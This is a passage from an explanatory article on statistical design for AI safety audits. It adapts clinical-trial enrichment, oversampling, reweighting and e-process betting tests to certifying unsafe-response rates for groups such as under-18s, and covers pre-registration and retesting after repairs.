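The FDA is willing to approve a drug tested mainly or only in an enriched population, but the claim has to match the patients studied. The label should describe how the investigators selected patients and which groups they did not study. A result from marker-positive patients would overstate the benefit for everyone else. If only 10% of patients are marker-positive and doctors widely prescribe the drug to the other 90%, its risks to them could outweigh its benefits to the 10%.

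The FDA is stricter when investigators introduce enrichment only after seeing interim results. It would accept the resulting finding without further study only if the evidence were highly compelling and the investigators had handled it carefully. If an AI developer's claim about under-18s fails but the results for 16- and 17-year-olds look good, the developer shouldn't use the same data to claim success for that older group.

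### Oversampling and reweighting

Enrichment can also help with safety testing. The FDA notes that recruiting patients at high risk of heart attacks makes it feasible to rule out a given level of cardiovascular risk with a trial of reasonable size. An AI developer can similarly *oversample* teenagers or people in crisis, giving them a larger share of the test set than they have among users.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of users and has an unsafe rate of 2%, while everyone else has a rate of 0.1%. The true average is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. The table compares two ways to collect 2,000 prompts, assuming each user sends the same number.

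| | Random sample | Half from the small group |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the small group | 40 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe responses expected in that group | 0.8 | 20 |
| Unsafe responses expected elsewhere | 2 | 1 |
| Expected unsafe rate, unweighted | 0.14% | 1.05% |
| Expected unsafe rate, reweighted | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Standard error for the small group | 2.2 points | 0.44 points |
| Standard error for the average | 0.08 points | 0.10 points |

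The random sample has a 45% chance of containing no unsafe responses from the small group. Oversampling makes the estimate for that group five times as precise and the estimate of the average only slightly less precise. But the unweighted rate of 1.05% is not the rate for any group or for users overall. To *reweight* it, the developer calculates the unsafe rate in each group, multiplies each rate by the group's true share of users, and adds the results.

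The developer should also publish the small group's own rate, because the reweighted average hides it. Suppose the half-and-half test produces the expected counts, 20 unsafe responses in the small group and one in the other. The 97.5% upper confidence bounds are then 3.1% and 0.56%. Weighting them by the groups' true shares gives an upper bound of 0.61% for the average, so the developer can certify that the average is below 1%. The lower bound for the small group is 1.2%, so an auditor using the same data could flag that group.

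Rates have to be reweighted before models are compared. A chapter in the *Handbook of Multiple Comparisons*, edited by Cui, Dickhaus and colleagues, explains that response rates combine in proportion to each group's prevalence, but ratios of those rates generally don't. Suppose the small group makes up 2% of users, and its unsafe rate fell from 4% with the previous model to 2% with the new one, while the rate for everyone else stayed at 0.1%. The average fell from 0.178% to 0.138%, an improvement of 22%. Averaging the two groups' improvements (50% and zero) by their share of users would wrongly give 1%.

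### Where AI testing differs from a trial

A drug trial can stop recruiting a group that isn't benefiting, and the drug's label can then leave that group out. An AI developer usually releases one product to everyone, so teenagers will still use it even if the developer drops them from the test. If early results for teenagers look bad, the developer should collect more data on them.

Trials enroll real patients, but a developer may have to test with simulated teenagers or simulated people in crisis. Adding simulated prompts reduces random error but doesn't make the simulation more realistic. Suppose the model's unsafe rate is 0.5% with simulated teenagers and 1.5% with real ones. The developer would wrongly certify this slice 22% of the time using the 299-prompt test, and 46% of the time using the larger test described earlier, with 773 prompts and three unsafe responses allowed. The developer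 can check the simulation against a smaller set of real conversations, if it has permission to use them.

Repeating an AI test is also far cheaper than repeating a trial. If a slice's true failure rate is at the 1% limit, a developer that draws 299 new prompts after each failed test and reports only the first pass has a 40% chance of certifying the slice within ten attempts. A drug also normally stays the same between stages, whereas a developer may patch its model after seeing the first results. The combination test then doesn't apply, because the two stages used different models.

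### Audits that choose the next prompt from earlier results

A two-stage design is often too rigid for an AI audit, because each response can suggest what to try next. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method for estimating differences between groups in which the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. The method can also handle a model owner who alters some answers to hide bias, as long as the chance of alteration is below one half.

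*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor even more freedom to choose any group at each step, based on everything seen so far, and to stop at any time. With ordinary p-values, an auditor who checks after every response and stops as soon as the p-value is low enough will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

Their method tests two null hypotheses:

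- The *model's null* is that the model meets a minimum performance level in every group above a certain size. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of a failure.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of prompts and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

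The auditor gathers evidence against the model's null hypothesis by placing bets. For example, if the limit is 1% unsafe responses, the auditor might start with $1 and bet that the rate in the chosen group is 5%. Each unsafe response multiplies the money by 5 (5% / 1%), and each safe response multiplies it by 0.96 (95% / 99%). On average, the auditor breaks even if the true rate is 1% and loses money if it is lower.

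The running total is an *e-process*, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. Under the null, the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. To test at level α, the auditor rejects the null when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. With the bets above, two unsafe responses in the first seven prompts would be enough to reject the null, as would three in the first 47.

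The auditor can switch groups without correcting for how many it tries, because if the null hypothesis about the model is true, no bet on any sufficiently large group is profitable on average. But a rejection shows only that some group fails and doesn't prove which one.

Zhou and colleagues also improve the bets. One version estimates the failure rate from earlier responses instead of fixing it at, say, 5%. Another divides the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that losses while the auditor is still learning don't use it all up. Combining the two gave the highest power among the adaptive methods.

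To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets that performance in the chosen groups is above the minimum. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this null can be useful before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure on the last attempt. The two tests need no correction for multiplicity, because the two nulls can't both be true.

### How well adaptive audits work

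Zhou and colleagues compared their method with fixed audits on three datasets. All the tests used a 5% significance level and counted only groups with at least 5% of the data.

| Data | Minimum accuracy | Most responses checked per audit | Simulated audits per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 science questions, with simulated errors | 85% | 250 | 100 per setting |
| 81 clinical notes, each checked in 28 categories | 83% | 400 | 40 |
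| 11,788 bird photographs, with simulated errors | 85% | 250 | 40 |

In the first experiment, the simulated model was worse at chemistry, with 25% accuracy in the most severe case. Adaptive auditors found the problem more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor given the problem area in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 questions.

The clinical experiment used real errors from a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but less than 83% of the time in 11 of the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

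These numbers don't carry over to a 1% safety limit, because chemistry made up 42% of the science questions and the gap between 25% and 85% accuracy is very large. When the limit is 1%, even an auditor that samples only the right group and bets on exactly the right rate needs more than 750 prompts on average to detect an unsafe rate of 2%, and more than 70 to detect a rate of 5%.

### What passing an audit means

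The model's null hypothesis covers only groups above the minimum size, so it can leave out the users an auditor is most worried about. The group in the earlier example had 2% of users and an unsafe rate of 2%, twice the limit. With a 5% minimum, the auditor would have to combine it with at least another 3% of users. If those other users have an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is 0.86%, which is within the limit. People in crisis make up 0.15% of users. Even if their unsafe rate were 20%, combining them with enough of the same other users to reach the 5% minimum would give a rate of about 0.7%.

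The auditor can lower the minimum group size, but smaller groups are harder to find. The auditor can also audit one part of the population at a time. In an audit of under-18s alone, a 5% minimum means 5% of under-18s.

Whether a model passes also depends on the auditor's skill. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a serious failure. Zhou and colleagues note that this is mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits. The 5% error rate limits the chance of passing a model with a serious failure only if the auditor's strategy would have found that failure. A developer that can pick its own auditor could therefore pass by choosing a weak one.

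The two nulls become exact opposites only if a large enough budget guarantees that the auditor will find any failure that exists. An auditor that keeps exploring can meet this condition in theory. In practice, a regulator could plant known failures in a test model and measure how often the auditor finds them.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the result of an audit with generated prompts describes the population that the generator produces, which may differ from real users. A failure found this way may affect fewer people than the minimum size suggests, and finding no failure doesn't show that real users are safe.

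### Certifying a named slice by betting

A developer can avoid relying on the auditor's skill by using bets to certify a slice chosen in advance. For under-18s, the null hypothesis is again that the unsafe rate is 1% or higher, and the developer bets that it is 0.1%. Each safe response multiplies the running total by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and each unsafe response divides it by 10. The developer certifies the slice if the total reaches 20.

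That takes 332 prompts if every response is safe, compared with 299 in the fixed test. If one response is unsafe, it takes 587. The extra 33 prompts are needed because this method lets testers continue after an unsafe response. Doing so would invalidate the fixed test. Each prompt must still be a fresh random draw from those that under-18s send.

The same method can control the per-user error rate. For the assistant with 20 slices, each claim must be tested at a level of about 1.02%, so the total has to reach 98 instead of 20. A slice with no unsafe responses then needs 507 prompts, compared with 457 in the fixed test.

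### What to fix before testing

*A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (2026) notes that regulators emphasize planning adaptations in advance and strong control of the family-wise error rate. IMpassion031 shows that investigators can still change the plan, provided they haven't seen results they could exploit by changing it. For an AI safety report, the developer should record at least these choices before seeing any results.

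| Choice | What could happen if the developer made it afterward |
|---|---|
| Slices | It could redraw a failed slice until the result passes |
| Limits and grading rules | It could set the limit just above the observed rate |
| Usage weights | It could choose the period in which the riskiest group was smallest |
| Error rate and target | It could pick whichever correction certifies more slices |

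The last choice can change whether a group passes. In the earlier example with four p-values, Spanish passed under per-user control but failed under Holm. An adaptive test also needs a fixed model version and, if it has two stages, fixed weights for combining them. With an e-process, the auditor can choose the next group and bet during the test, but must place each bet before seeing the response. The limit, level and minimum group size must stay fixed.

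### Retesting groups discovered later

No developer can list every vulnerable group in advance, so an audit should also look for new ones. But when an audit compares many groups, the highest measured unsafe rate will usually be above that group's true rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 groups with 100 separate prompts each, and every group has a true unsafe rate of 1%. There is an 81% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 3% or more.

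The solution is to find a group with one set of data and test it with another. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) does this for some characteristics in a method that searches for groups a model serves badly. When a characteristic has several categories with no natural order, such as occupation, one version of the method uses half the data to rank the categories by the model's average error. It then uses the other half to test whether the model's performance differs between them.

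After finding a group with a suspected problem, the auditor should define it precisely enough for someone else to draw new prompts from it, such as "under-18s who ask about medication doses" rather than "users like the ones in these 12 failures". The auditor then tests only the new prompts, correcting for the number of discovered groups being retested. Meanwhile, the developer can add a safeguard as a precaution, before the results are in.

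If the developer repairs the model and wants to certify it for the group, it needs another set of new prompts, because the repair may work only on the prompts that revealed the problem. The group also becomes an additional slice, so the developer should recalculate the error rates to include it. The developer should also retest the other slices on the repaired model, since a repair for one group can worsen responses to another.

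A developer that retests after each repair has several chances to pass by luck. It can allow for this by dividing the error rate between the attempts in advance, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and 0.625% for the third. With zero-failure tests, those attempts need 368, 437 and 505 new prompts. The chance of falsely certifying the group in any of the three is then below 5%, even if none of the repairs works.
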